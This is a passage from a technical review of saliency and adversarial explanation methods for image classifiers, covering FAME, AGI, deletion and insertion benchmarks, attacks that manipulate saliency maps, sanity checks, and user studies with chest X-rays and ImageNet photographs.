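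For ImageNet, Zhang and Günther left out ROAD's insertion test. They reason that recognising an object takes large connected regions, while pixel-level methods mark smaller, separate ones. That may be a fair objection, but the unblurred maps of Elliott and colleagues did worst on insertion, so the published scores may not show where FAME is weaker.

They did run both deletion and insertion on face recognition, where a network decides whether two photographs show the same person. The score here is the area under the curve of verification accuracy as pixels disappear or return. For pairs of frontal and profile faces, their deepest network gave these results:

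| Heat map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.91 | 85.21 |
| Grad-CAM, element by element | 59.26 | 94.36 |
| FAME | 55.82 | 96.24 |

Most of the gap between Grad-CAM and FAME disappears when Grad-CAM keeps a separate gradient for each activation, which matters here because these networks don't pool their feature maps. FAME still scores slightly higher than this corrected version, but it takes about 3 seconds per pair of faces, compared with 0.5 for Grad-CAM. Fewer steps would shorten that time. The maps for ImageNet photographs settled after roughly 75 to 200 steps, and steps beyond 300 mainly added heat in the background.

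### Adding up slopes along an attack

FAME and the perceptual-loss method record how much an attack changed each pixel, but a large change to a pixel can have little effect on the class score. Other methods multiply each change by the score's sensitivity to that pixel. They build on Integrated Gradients, which starts from a reference image, usually all black, and gradually blends in the photograph. At each step, it multiplies the change in each pixel's value by the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel. It then adds up each pixel's products across the steps. The sum of these totals over all pixels equals the difference in class score between the photograph and the reference.

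Integrated Gradients has trouble with dark objects when its reference is a black picture, because a black pixel never changes as the photograph fades in and so always gets a score of zero. In one example, it failed to mark the shadowed body of an elephant. *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2021) replaces the black picture with adversarial examples, which depend only on the photograph and the network.

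Their method, known as AGI, chooses a wrong class and moves every pixel value by a fixed amount, up or down, in whichever direction raises that class's score. It repeats this until the network gives the wrong label or the steps run out. Along the way it computes

$$a_j = -\sum_k \frac{\partial f^t}{\partial x_j}\big(x^{(k)}\big)\; d_j^{(k)}$$

where $f^t$ is the output for the true class, $x^{(k)}$ is the picture at step $k$ and $d_j^{(k)}$ is the change to value $j$ at that step. For ImageNet, the method does this for 20 randomly chosen wrong classes and adds the results.

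Suppose the output for the true class is $3a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are pixel values, and a step lowers both by 0.05. A map of how much each pixel changed would show them as equally bright. AGI gives 0.15 to $a$ and 0.05 to $b$, which add up to the 0.2 by which the output fell. But these numbers measure the effect of moving from the photograph to an adversarial example, so they may not match what each pixel contributed to the original answer.

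A map for a single wrong class is contrastive. In one photograph, the map for "koala" against "toilet tissue" marked only the koala, while the map for "koala" against "polecat" also marked the tree trunk. Pan and colleagues suggest that the second map included the trunk because koalas live in trees and polecats don't.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, AGI had better insertion scores than Integrated Gradients but worse deletion scores. With Inception-v3, AGI scored 0.561 on insertion and 0.048 on deletion, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.294 and 0.032. The pattern was the same with ResNet-152. Pan and colleagues argue that such low deletion scores carry little information, because removing pixels can itself act as an adversarial attack. If they are right, the deletion score of 0.07 that Elliott and colleagues reported is also less informative.

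Several later methods vary the attack. *MFABA* (2023) assigns importance by exploring the decision boundary. *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (Zhu and Zhang, 2024) keeps the search close to the photograph, because the intermediate images may otherwise be unlike anything the network was trained on. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces AttEXplore++, which uses attacks designed to fool other networks as well as the one under study. On Inception-v3, AttEXplore++ scored 0.534 on insertion, compared with 0.423 for AGI. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues give insertion more weight than deletion, for much the same reason as Pan and colleagues. On MaxViT-T, a newer kind of network, SmoothGrad did slightly better than AttEXplore++ on insertion and clearly better on deletion.

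The scores differ greatly between studies. Both of the studies below tested Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Insertion score | Pan and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the pixels | 0.537 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.294 | 0.227 |
| AGI | 0.561 | 0.423 |

AGI scores highest in both columns, but it leads a simple gradient map by 0.024 in one and 0.225 in the other. The gradient map beats Integrated Gradients in one study and loses to it in the other. These differences may come from the choice of photographs or the processing of the maps. Because results vary this much between studies, one can't compare AGI's score from one paper with Grad-CAM's from another.

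*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* and *FRInGe* (2026) both use Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI) as a baseline but leave out Grad-CAM. Their results show how AGI compares with other methods that add up gradients along a path, but not whether it improves on Grad-CAM.

### When the benchmark matches the method

*FRInGe* also reports that BlurIG, a relative of Integrated Gradients that moves from a blurred picture to a sharp one, had the best deletion and insertion scores among the existing methods. The tests removed pixels by blurring them, which may be why BlurIG ranked first. Under the same blurring, but with a measure that also accounts for the size of each value, the paper's own method did better than BlurIG on most networks.

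Overlap and deletion can also rank the same maps differently. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), Score-CAM had the highest overlap with the outlines of birds but a worse deletion score than the paper's own method (0.426 against 0.164, where lower is better). According to the paper, smooth maps such as Score-CAM's tend to cover broad regions of the object, while its own method emphasises edges and smaller parts. Score-CAM is the better choice for finding the bird, but there is more reason to use the paper's method to learn which details affect the classifier's score.

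For adversarial heat maps, the most relevant results come from tests of the network's response. On these tests, the perceptual-loss map roughly equals Grad-CAM when some blur is added, and FAME is better at picking out a small share of the pixels. Both results come from the methods' developers.

### What the reduction throws away

Turning a perturbation into a heat map discards the direction and colour of each change, which were the main reasons to prefer an adversarial explanation to Grad-CAM. In the sandwich example from Woods and colleagues, raising the "donut" score added a hole and lowering it removed the round shape, but both heat maps would show bright areas on the bun. Two classifiers could even produce identical maps when one responds to darker stripes and the other to lighter ones.

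Some of the pattern can survive if the map isn't blurred. Deepening a cube's colour would mark its whole surface, while sharpening its corners would mark only the corners. Such detail let Elliott and colleagues notice that their maps filled the interiors of objects. But a blur wide enough to do well on insertion or the pointing game removes much of this detail.

The perturbations used for the benchmark scores also came from ordinary networks, not robust ones, and most would have been unreadable even in full colour. The scores therefore don't measure how good Woods and colleagues' adversarial explanations are.

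A method can keep colour and still be tested by deletion. Zhang and Günther mention that FAME could make a separate map for each colour, but leave this to future work. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, optimise a mask with a separate value for each colour at each pixel. The network can classify the masked photograph, so one can check directly how much of the score remains.

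Wagner and colleagues keep out adversarial changes by limiting each unit's response to the masked picture to no more than its response to the original. In one test, they produced an explanation for "limousine" from a photograph of a lizard, but failed when they applied this rule. The rule makes the mask better evidence of what was already in the photograph, but it also excludes the kind of change that Woods and colleagues were looking for, such as a gap that would have made the truck recognisable.

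## When the perturbation and the heat map disagree, which one is wrong?

Benchmarks score heat maps and perturbations separately, but Woods and colleagues compared them on the same image and took a mismatch as evidence against the heat map. They reasoned that if a saliency method reliably explained a network's decision, an adversarial example should mainly change the regions the method marks.

### A test on a chest X-ray

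Woods and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays published by the Japanese Society of Radiological Technology. The set has 247 images, and 154 of them contain a single lung nodule at a known position. They trained an ordinary network to propose five positions per X-ray, and counted a nodule as found if one of these lay within 2.5 cm of its centre. The network found 66% of the nodules.

Woods and colleagues made a LIME explanation, a Grad-CAM map and an adversarial example for one X-ray. The LIME explanation made no intuitive sense to them. Grad-CAM marked the high-contrast borders of the nodule, which seemed reasonable for the network to use. The adversarial perturbation was too faint to see and completely changed the output, but it didn't fall where Grad-CAM or LIME had marked the image. They conclude that neither LIME nor Grad-CAM reliably shows the main factors behind the network's output.

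They judged the overlap by eye on this one X-ray and gave no score. A score would need a baseline, because two unrelated areas that each cover a tenth of a picture would overlap on about 1% of it by chance. The LIME result might even be accurate, since a network that misses a third of the nodules may rely on something that makes no sense to a person.

Part of the mismatch probably came from using an ordinary network. When Woods and colleagues made the X-ray network more robust, the perturbation needed to change its output became larger and more concentrated. But they also report that the perturbations for their robust ImageNet network often missed the areas that Grad-CAM marked, as in the photograph of the Cairn terrier.

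### Why a mismatch need not be an error

An attack changes the pixels where a small change moves the score most. The argument assumes that these pixels also supported the original answer, but a network can be sensitive to pixels that contributed nothing to that answer.

Suppose a network's "nodule" score is a weighted sum of 150,528 input values, all equal to 0.5. The nodule covers 1,000 of them, each with a weight of 0.05. The other 149,528 have weights of 0.01 or −0.01, in equal numbers. The nodule contributes 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 25 to the score, and the other values contribute nothing in total because their positive and negative terms cancel. A correct heat map would mark only the nodule.

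The best L2 attack changes each value in proportion to its slope. The share of the squared change that falls outside the nodule is

$$\frac{149{,}528 \times 0.01^2}{149{,}528 \times 0.01^2 + 1{,}000 \times 0.05^2} = \frac{14.95}{17.45} \approx 86\%$$

Most of the total change therefore falls outside the nodule, even though the heat map is right. But the attack changes each value in the nodule five times as much as any value elsewhere, so a picture of the perturbation would be brightest there. Whether the attack "mainly" changes the nodule depends on whether one adds up the changes or looks for the largest ones, and Woods and colleagues don't say which they mean.

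An L2 perturbation this faint is probably close to a rescaled pixel gradient. If so, the X-ray test compared Grad-CAM with what was roughly a pixel-gradient map, and the two kinds of map often look different on the same photograph.

The premise is even weaker for the ImageNet examples, because those perturbations raised the score of a chosen class. A search that opens a gap between a truck's cab and its trailer adds evidence that the photograph lacked, and this new evidence need not be in the same place as the existing evidence.

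Woods and colleagues blame the mismatch on Grad-CAM being a linear approximation of a non-linear network, but for many networks this can't be the whole reason. In a standard ResNet, the step from the last feature maps to the logits is linear, and Grad-CAM describes it exactly. The non-linear part lies between the pixels and the feature maps. Grad-CAM doesn't approximate that part, and instead treats each cell of the feature maps as standing for the pixels beneath it.

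### Which pixels a cell depends on

Zhang and Günther tested this assumption with the attack they use for FAME. They chose one cell of a 7 × 7 feature map and altered the photograph step by step to push the activations of every channel at that cell towards zero. The quantity they minimised was

$$\mathcal{L}_k = \sum_c |a_c[k]|$$

where $a_c[k]$ is the activation of channel $c$ at cell $k$. They then blurred the size of the change at each pixel to make a map of the pixels that influence the cell, and repeated this for all 49 cells.

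Zhang and Günther conclude that enlarging a deep network's feature map to image size can mislead. On a photograph of a bear, some cells in the feature map of a 101-layer ResNet depended mostly on a small part of the animal, such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In a 34-layer face recognition network, each cell depended on a fairly fixed local area, but in face recognition networks of 50 and 101 layers, cells in the top row of the map depended on the centre of the face.

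The cells are unlikely to depend only on their own patches, because a 3 × 3 filter combines each cell with its eight neighbours. Three such layers in a row on a 7 × 7 grid are enough for the middle cell to depend on all 49 cells. You can't tell from a network's design how strong the distant influences are, and the test is less conclusive about their strength. Zhang and Günther present example images without measuring the spread, and an attack can exaggerate it. As with the nodule, a cell could get nearly all its activation from the patch beneath it while most of the perturbation falls elsewhere.

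The result is still worth taking seriously. The same attack stayed local in the 34-layer network, so it doesn't scatter changes across the picture in every network. The blur is also too narrow to produce the effect, because it is only 7.7 pixels wide, about a quarter of a cell. But a deeper network might be easier to disturb through distant pixels that it doesn't normally use.

The dispute is about whether perturbations reliably show what matters, so a test that uses perturbations can't settle it alone. To check the result without an attack, one could replace everything outside a cell's patch with part of another photograph and measure how much the cell's activations change. If they hardly change, Grad-CAM's assumption is good enough for that cell.

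If cells depend on distant pixels, the heat map and the perturbation on the X-ray could both be partly right. The cells over the nodule's border may have supported the answer, and the attack may have weakened them by changing pixels elsewhere. Comparing the cells' activations before and after the attack would show whether this happened.

### Confining the attack to the marked pixels

Hsieh and colleagues (2021) use attacks to score a saliency map in a way that avoids some of these problems. They don't look at where an unrestricted attack falls. They restrict the attack and measure how large it has to be. For a set $S$ of marked pixels, the two quantities are

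$$\varepsilon_{\text{in}} = \min_\delta \|\delta\| \;\text{ with } \delta = 0 \text{ outside } S, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{out}} = \min_\delta \|\delta\| \;\text{ with } \delta = 0 \text{ inside } S$$

where in both cases $\delta$ must change the network's label. If the map has marked the pixels that matter, a small change to them should be enough, so $\varepsilon_{\text{in}}$ should be low. An attack that has to leave them alone should need a larger change, so $\varepsilon_{\text{out}}$ should be high.

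If a linear score has to fall by $m$ to change the label, the smallest attack on a set of values has an L2 norm of $m$ divided by the L2 norm of their slopes. The table applies this to the nodule example with $m = 1$.

| Marked values | Smallest attack inside | Smallest attack outside |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 in the nodule | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 elsewhere | 3.16 | 0.24 |

The correct map does better in both columns than a map that marks the same number of values elsewhere. This comparison improves on the overlap argument, under which the 86% outside the nodule would have counted against the correct map. The areas compared must be the same size, because a larger area always makes the attack inside it easier and the attack outside it harder.

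Robustness-based scores still depend on slopes alone. For a linear network, the best set of 1,000 values is the 1,000 with the steepest slopes. A plain gradient map would therefore always score best, even if those pixels were black and contributed nothing to the class score. The measured attack sizes are also upper limits, since a better search might find a smaller attack. Robustness-based scoring suits a user who wants to know which pixels could change the answer, but it favors methods that follow gradients over Grad-CAM.

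### Attacks on the map itself

Woods and colleagues also claim that an imperceptible change to the image invalidates the whole explanation from Grad-CAM or LIME. This could happen, for example, if the network's prediction changes while the map stays the same. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, attacked ImageNet photographs with three standard methods and compared the maps for VGG-16's predicted class before and after. For every existing saliency method they show, the two maps looked the same although the prediction had changed.

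Selvaraju and colleagues had presented this stability as a strength, because Grad-CAM still found the dog in a photograph that the network now called an airliner. Gu and Tresp accept that one could see it that way, but argue that a different decision needs a different explanation. They suggest that the same pixels can support the scores of several classes, so an explanation should account for the difference between the scores. To do this, they take the guided backpropagation maps for two classes, rescale each colour channel by its total, and subtract one map from the other. On a photograph of a sheepdog, this marked the head when the network was right, and the background and parts of the body after an attack.

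The opposite can also happen, with a new map for the same answer. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, turned the adversarial attack on the explanation. They searched for

$$\arg\max_\delta \; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

and required the predicted label to stay the same. Here $I$ is the saliency map and $D$ measures how much it changes. One version of the attack lowers the importance of the pixels that ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as it can, and a third pushes importance into a chosen region. In examples with a limit of 8 grey levels, the maps shifted to parts of the picture that no person would consider relevant. The attacks worked on gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activation with its activation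 on a reference image.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the whole map. They minimised

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the saliency map, $h^t$ the map they wanted, and $g$ the network's output. They could give a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat, or a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". With VGG-16, they did this for 100 images with each of six methods, including guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

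They explain this by the curvature of the network's output. Consider all the images that get the same score as the original. They form a surface, and the gradient at each image points straight out of it. On a flat surface the gradient would point the same way everywhere, but on a sharply curved one it turns within a short distance. Take two pixel values for which the images of equal score lie on a circle with a radius of 0.1. Moving a quarter of the way round, a distance of only 0.16, turns the gradient by 90 degrees. A map that gave all the importance to one pixel now gives it all to the other, although the score is the same. In general, for a gradient $n$ rescaled to length 1,

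$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two images along the surface and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature nearby, which is 10 for the circle.

ReLU units make the surface worse because their sharp corners become kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore compute the map on a copy of the network that replaces each ReLU with the smooth function $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta v})$. The maximum possible curvature is proportional to $\beta$, and lowering $\beta$ to about 1 was enough to restore the original maps. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network. With both methods, the map explains a smoother function than the one that made the decision.

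Neither group attacked Grad-CAM, so these results don't show that its maps are as fragile. The manipulated gradient maps accurately showed the slopes at the altered image. The mistake is to treat the slopes at one point as the reasons for the decision. An adversarial explanation might be more stable, because its search covers a longer distance and so depends less on that one point, but neither group tested this. One could test it by making an imperceptible change to the photograph, designed to redirect the search, and comparing the explanations before and after the change.

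### Networks trained to mislead

Someone who controls the training can mislead users without altering the photographs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason. Realistic images lie on a manifold, and a function defined there can be extended to the rest of the space with any slopes in the directions that lead away from it. So two networks could agree on every realistic photograph and have completely different gradient maps. Slopes chosen this way could also misdirect an adversarial search, at least in its early steps.

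Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, also misled Grad-CAM in practice. They trained networks both to classify correctly and to produce a map that marks only the border of the picture. The target map was a 7 × 7 grid with 28 cells lit around the edge and a blank centre. One task was to tell photographs of real eyes from six other kinds, such as printouts and artificial eyes. Networks trained with the misleading target had an accuracy score of 0.977, compared with 0.972 for networks trained with maps that people had drawn. The Grad-CAM maps followed the planted border, and a user could not have detected this from the accuracy score.

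Piland and colleagues trace this to Grad-CAM's use of a single logit, the same weakness that Srinivas and Fleuret had pointed out. DiffGradCAM replaces the logit $y^c$ in Grad-CAM's formula with its lead over the other classes. In the version that worked best on most networks, this is the lead over their average:

$$\Delta^c = y^c - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne c} y^j$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. If training adds the same amount to every logit, it cancels out of $\Delta^c$. On four ImageNet networks that nobody had tampered with, the maps were almost identical to Grad-CAM's, with a mean squared difference below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

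Piland and colleagues then trained the four networks for one more pass through ImageNet with the border as the target, and compared the maps for 5,000 photographs before and after this training. The table shows the mean squared difference, so a lower number means the training changed the map less. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately.

| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
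|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DiffGradCAM++ | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

Subtracting the average greatly reduced the change on three networks but had no effect on ConvNeXt. Grad-CAM++ changed almost as little without the subtraction, so comparing logits is not the only thing that helps. The training also doesn't seem to have targeted $\Delta^c$ itself. Someone who knew that a user relied on DiffGradCAM could try to train against it.

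In a network that averages its feature maps before a linear layer, the border cells that Grad-CAM marks must add to the logit. They may add the same amount to every class, in which case DiffGradCAM's subtraction would remove their contribution. If cells can draw on distant pixels, though, training could also move real evidence about the centre of the picture into the border cells. DiffGradCAM would then correctly mark those cells because they affect the decision, but the enlarged map would still highlight the wrong pixels.

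### Randomising the network

Even without manipulation, a map may contain little information about the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network. To test a map, the paper proposed destroying what the network has learned and seeing whether the map changes.

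In one test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the pixels. In another, it shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until the network had memorised more than 95% of them. That network could only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

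Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed however many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM gets its fine detail from guided backpropagation, so its failure is unsurprising. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird in one photograph stayed visible on the map after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the map's values stopped matching the original as soon as the top layers were randomized.

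Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on how similarity is measured. By structural similarity, which compares local patterns in two images, its maps for Inception-v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM's maps are so smooth that any two of them have much in common.

Elliott and colleagues ran the test on their perceptual-loss perturbations with a 19-layer VGG network and three photographs. As they randomised more layers, the marked area spread from the relevant object to other objects and textured regions, then mostly disappeared. They judged this by eye, so it is weaker evidence than the measurements for Grad-CAM, but the maps clearly depended on the trained weights. The test is easy to pass, though, since even a pattern of random dots computed from the weights would pass it.

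A saliency method may also fail a sanity check without being wrong. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and an untrained one may too, so similar maps for the two networks could both be right. The same could be true of ImageNet photographs with one object in the middle.

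Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and gave the pair the label of the photograph whose class was on the first of two lists. A ResNet-18 learned to label 77% of the test pairs correctly. In their examples, its guided backpropagation map marked only the espresso, while the map from a random network marked both photographs. Guided backpropagation therefore passes the test on this task, and they conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to it. Their examples show that the method can respond to what a network has learned, but it still fails on ordinary photographs, where a user can't tell a trained network's map from an untrained one's.

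Such pairs would test the overlap argument better than a chest X-ray, because the researcher knows which half of the picture decides the label. For a pair that the network labels correctly, a Grad-CAM map for "espresso" that marked the baboon would be wrong. A perturbation that lowered the "espresso" score by changing mostly the baboon would also be a poor guide to the evidence. The search would have to aim to lower that score rather than raise another, because turning the baboon into a banana would be a valid way to get the label "banana".

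## Which explanations help people understand a classifier?

A person can misread an explanation even if it is faithful to the network. Some researchers have tested what people learn from explanations by asking them to predict a classifier's output, catch its mistakes or learn a task. Others have only asked people to rate the explanations.

### Altered chest X-rays compared with saliency maps

Most direct comparisons of altered images with saliency maps use chest X-rays. In *GANterfactual* (2022), Mertes, Huber and colleagues used an image generator to make X-rays with signs of pneumonia look healthy to a classifier, and the reverse. In a study aimed at medical non-experts, they showed each of 118 people either these counterfactual images, LIME explanations, or maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, a saliency method that passes the class score back through the network layer by layer.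 People who saw the counterfactual images were significantly better at predicting the classifier's answers and reported more trust and satisfaction.

In *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (2023), Singla, Eslami and colleagues compared explanations in a study with radiology residents. Of the explanations tested, which included saliency maps, only their generated counterfactual images significantly improved the residents' understanding compared with no explanation. But the residents rated their own understanding, which is weaker evidence than correct predictions would be.

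*Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) tested whether radiologists could tell a classifier's correct predictions from its false positives, where it reports a disease that isn't there. The paper's method makes a short animation in which the features behind the prediction gradually fade from the X-ray. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, each judged 240 X-rays twice, once with the animation and a heat map of its changes, and once with three saliency maps (pixel gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients). The classifier had reported one of six conditions in every X-ray, and half of its reports were false positives.

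The radiologists rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5. With a perfect explanation, they would rate every correct prediction 5 and every false positive 1. The table shows the average rating with the animation minus the average with the saliency maps. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a shorter account of the same study, gives the results for the two conditions that improved most.

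| Condition | Correct predictions | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| All six | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | +0.23 | −0.03 |

The rise of 0.15 for correct predictions was statistically significant (p = 0.01), while the change for false positives was not (p = 0.57). But evidence that the animation helped the radiologists tell the two apart would be a larger rise for correct predictions than for false positives. The difference is 0.11, with a standard error of about 0.09 if we treat all the pairs of ratings as independent, so it could easily be chance. Cohen and colleagues had expected lower ratings for false positives and say the result raises concerns about overconfidence, although some of the labels may also have been wrong.

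The results for mass and atelectasis look better, but each average comes from only 40 pairs of ratings, and these are the best two of six conditions. The improvement on masses may have come from cases where the classifier mistook a port, a small device implanted under the skin, for a mass. The animation shrank the port, so the radiologist could see what had caused the error.

One radiologist also suspected that the classifier recognised pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung, by the chest tube doctors use to treat it. The heat maps are consistent with this. For pneumothorax, every method's maps had an average overlap of only 0.01 to 0.03 with the area experts outlined, although the classifier was reasonably accurate. A low overlap can also come from a poor map or a poor outline, so erasing the tube from the X-ray would be a better test.

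The study had only two readers, and both could see which kind of explanation they were using. One, listed as E.Z., shares initials with co-author Evan Zucker. Unlike the saliency maps, the animation moved, looked like an X-ray and came with only one heat map. The higher confidence may therefore have come partly from the presentation.

All three studies used counterfactual images from models that had learned to produce realistic X-rays, and none tested raw adversarial explanations. No controlled study appears to have compared adversarial explanations with Grad-CAM for helping people understand a classifier. Woods and colleagues interpreted both kinds themselves and concluded that their adversarial explanations were more informative. The chest X-ray studies give some reason to expect that altered images can help, but a raw adversarial explanation may be harder to read than a generated X-ray.

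### Can saliency maps help people catch mistakes?

In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) tested saliency maps on unaltered photographs that a network confidently mislabels. People easily recognise the objects in these photographs and tend to assume that the network does too, so they don't expect the mistake.

The 160 participants saw a photograph and two labels, and chose the label they thought a ResNet-50 gave. When the network was wrong, the options were its answer and the true label, such as "breastplate" and "accordion" for a photograph of an accordion. When the network was right, the other option was the label it most often confused with the true one. One group of 40 saw no explanation, a second saw saliency maps, a third saw example photographs of both labels, and the last saw both maps and examples. The maps and examples came from a method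 that selects whatever would best teach a simulated learner the network's answer, so the study did not test Grad-CAM.

The table converts the coefficients of their statistical model into the accuracy it predicts for a typical participant. Guessing would give 50%.

| Photograph | No explanation | Saliency maps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, network right | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |
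| Ordinary, network wrong | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Natural adversarial, network wrong | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |

Without an explanation, people tended to expect the network to be right and failed to anticipate nearly three quarters of its mistakes. Saliency maps made them much better at anticipating these mistakes, but still no better than chance. Folke and colleagues suggest that the maps helped most with the natural adversarial photographs because the network tends to rely on strange features in them, which a map can reveal.

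Some of the improvement may only reflect greater suspicion. A person who came to expect more mistakes everywhere would do better when the network was wrong and worse when it was right, without having learned to tell the two apart. This gain and loss would be equal on the log-odds scale of the statistical model. The maps raised accuracy by 0.72 for mistakes on ordinary photographs and lowered it by 0.70 when the network was right, so suspicion could explain nearly all of that gain. The gain was larger for the natural adversarial photographs, at 1.01, which suggests that the maps helped people spot some of these mistakes.

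How much saliency maps help in practice depends on how often the network is wrong. On ordinary photographs, they lowered people's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points when the network was right and raised it by 16.3 when the network was wrong. At those rates, the maps improve overall accuracy only if the network mislabels more than about 14% of ordinary photographs.

Other studies have found less benefit. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, tested 320 lay users and 11 experts who worked with a classifier's answers. Saliency maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training photographs. When people had to tell dog breeds apart, those with maps did worse than the classifier alone.

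*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be easier to interpret, in studies with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations led people to trust even incorrect predictions, and people had trouble using the explanations to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. This is a more direct test of Grad-CAM than the study by Folke and colleagues, and its result is less encouraging. But it measures whether people can judge single predictions. An explanation that doesn't help with that might still help someone find a fault that runs through the whole dataset.

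Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested for that kind of understanding with 1,150 participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. People first studied photographs together with the classifier's answers and saliency maps, then predicted its answers on new photographs without maps. They therefore couldn't read the answer off the explanation, and had to learn a rule about the classifier and apply it.

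The results depended on the task. Saliency maps helped when a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, which makes sense because snow and fur are in different parts of the picture. Several methods also helped people learn how a classifier identified leaves. No method helped on a set of ImageNet photographs that the classifier often got wrong. Colin and colleagues conclude that the field needs explanations that give people a different kind of information, not just better saliency maps.

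Adversarial explanations give a different kind of information, and the same design could test whether it is useful. One group would study Grad-CAM maps of a robust network, another would study adversarial explanations of the same network, and a control group would see only the photographs and the network's answers. All three would then predict the network's answers on new, unaltered photographs. The groups would all need to study the same network, since otherwise one group might do better only because its network was easier to predict.

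### Why higher ratings don't show better understanding

Robust networks have cleaner gradients, and people prefer the saliency maps made from them. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, surveyed 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each student rated pixel-gradient maps for 10 small photographs from CIFAR-10 and 10 pictures of clothing. For each picture, they saw a map from an ordinary network, one from an adversarially trained network, and one from an adversarially trained network that also blurs its early feature maps. They did not know which network had produced each map.

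On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the students rated whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification because of the map. They also compared the three maps side by side and chose the one they found easiest to understand. The last column of the table gives each network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

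| Network | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% | 90.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% | 80.5% |
| Adversarially trained, with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% | 80.8% |

The students described the ordinary network's maps as too noisy and the maps from plain adversarial training as sharper but incomplete. They liked the smoothed maps because they matched the object better, though they rated them only slightly above the neutral midpoint of 3.

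The students trusted the ordinary network least, though it was more accurate than the other two, by about 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and a similar margin on the clothing pictures. They were rating single classifications, so they weren't necessarily wrong about any of them. But someone who chose the network whose maps inspired the most trust would get about twice as many mistakes on unaltered images as with the ordinary network.

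The ratings also don't follow the maps' measured faithfulness very closely. Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness with ROAD, the pixel-removal test. Gradient maps on CIFAR-10 scored 0.20 for the ordinary network, 0.23 with adversarial training and 0.24 with smoothing. On the clothing pictures, they scored 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23. Trust rose by a full point on a five-point scale, while faithfulness hardly changed. Small differences between these scores mean little because the scores come from different networks, but there is no sign of an improvement that would justify so much more trust.

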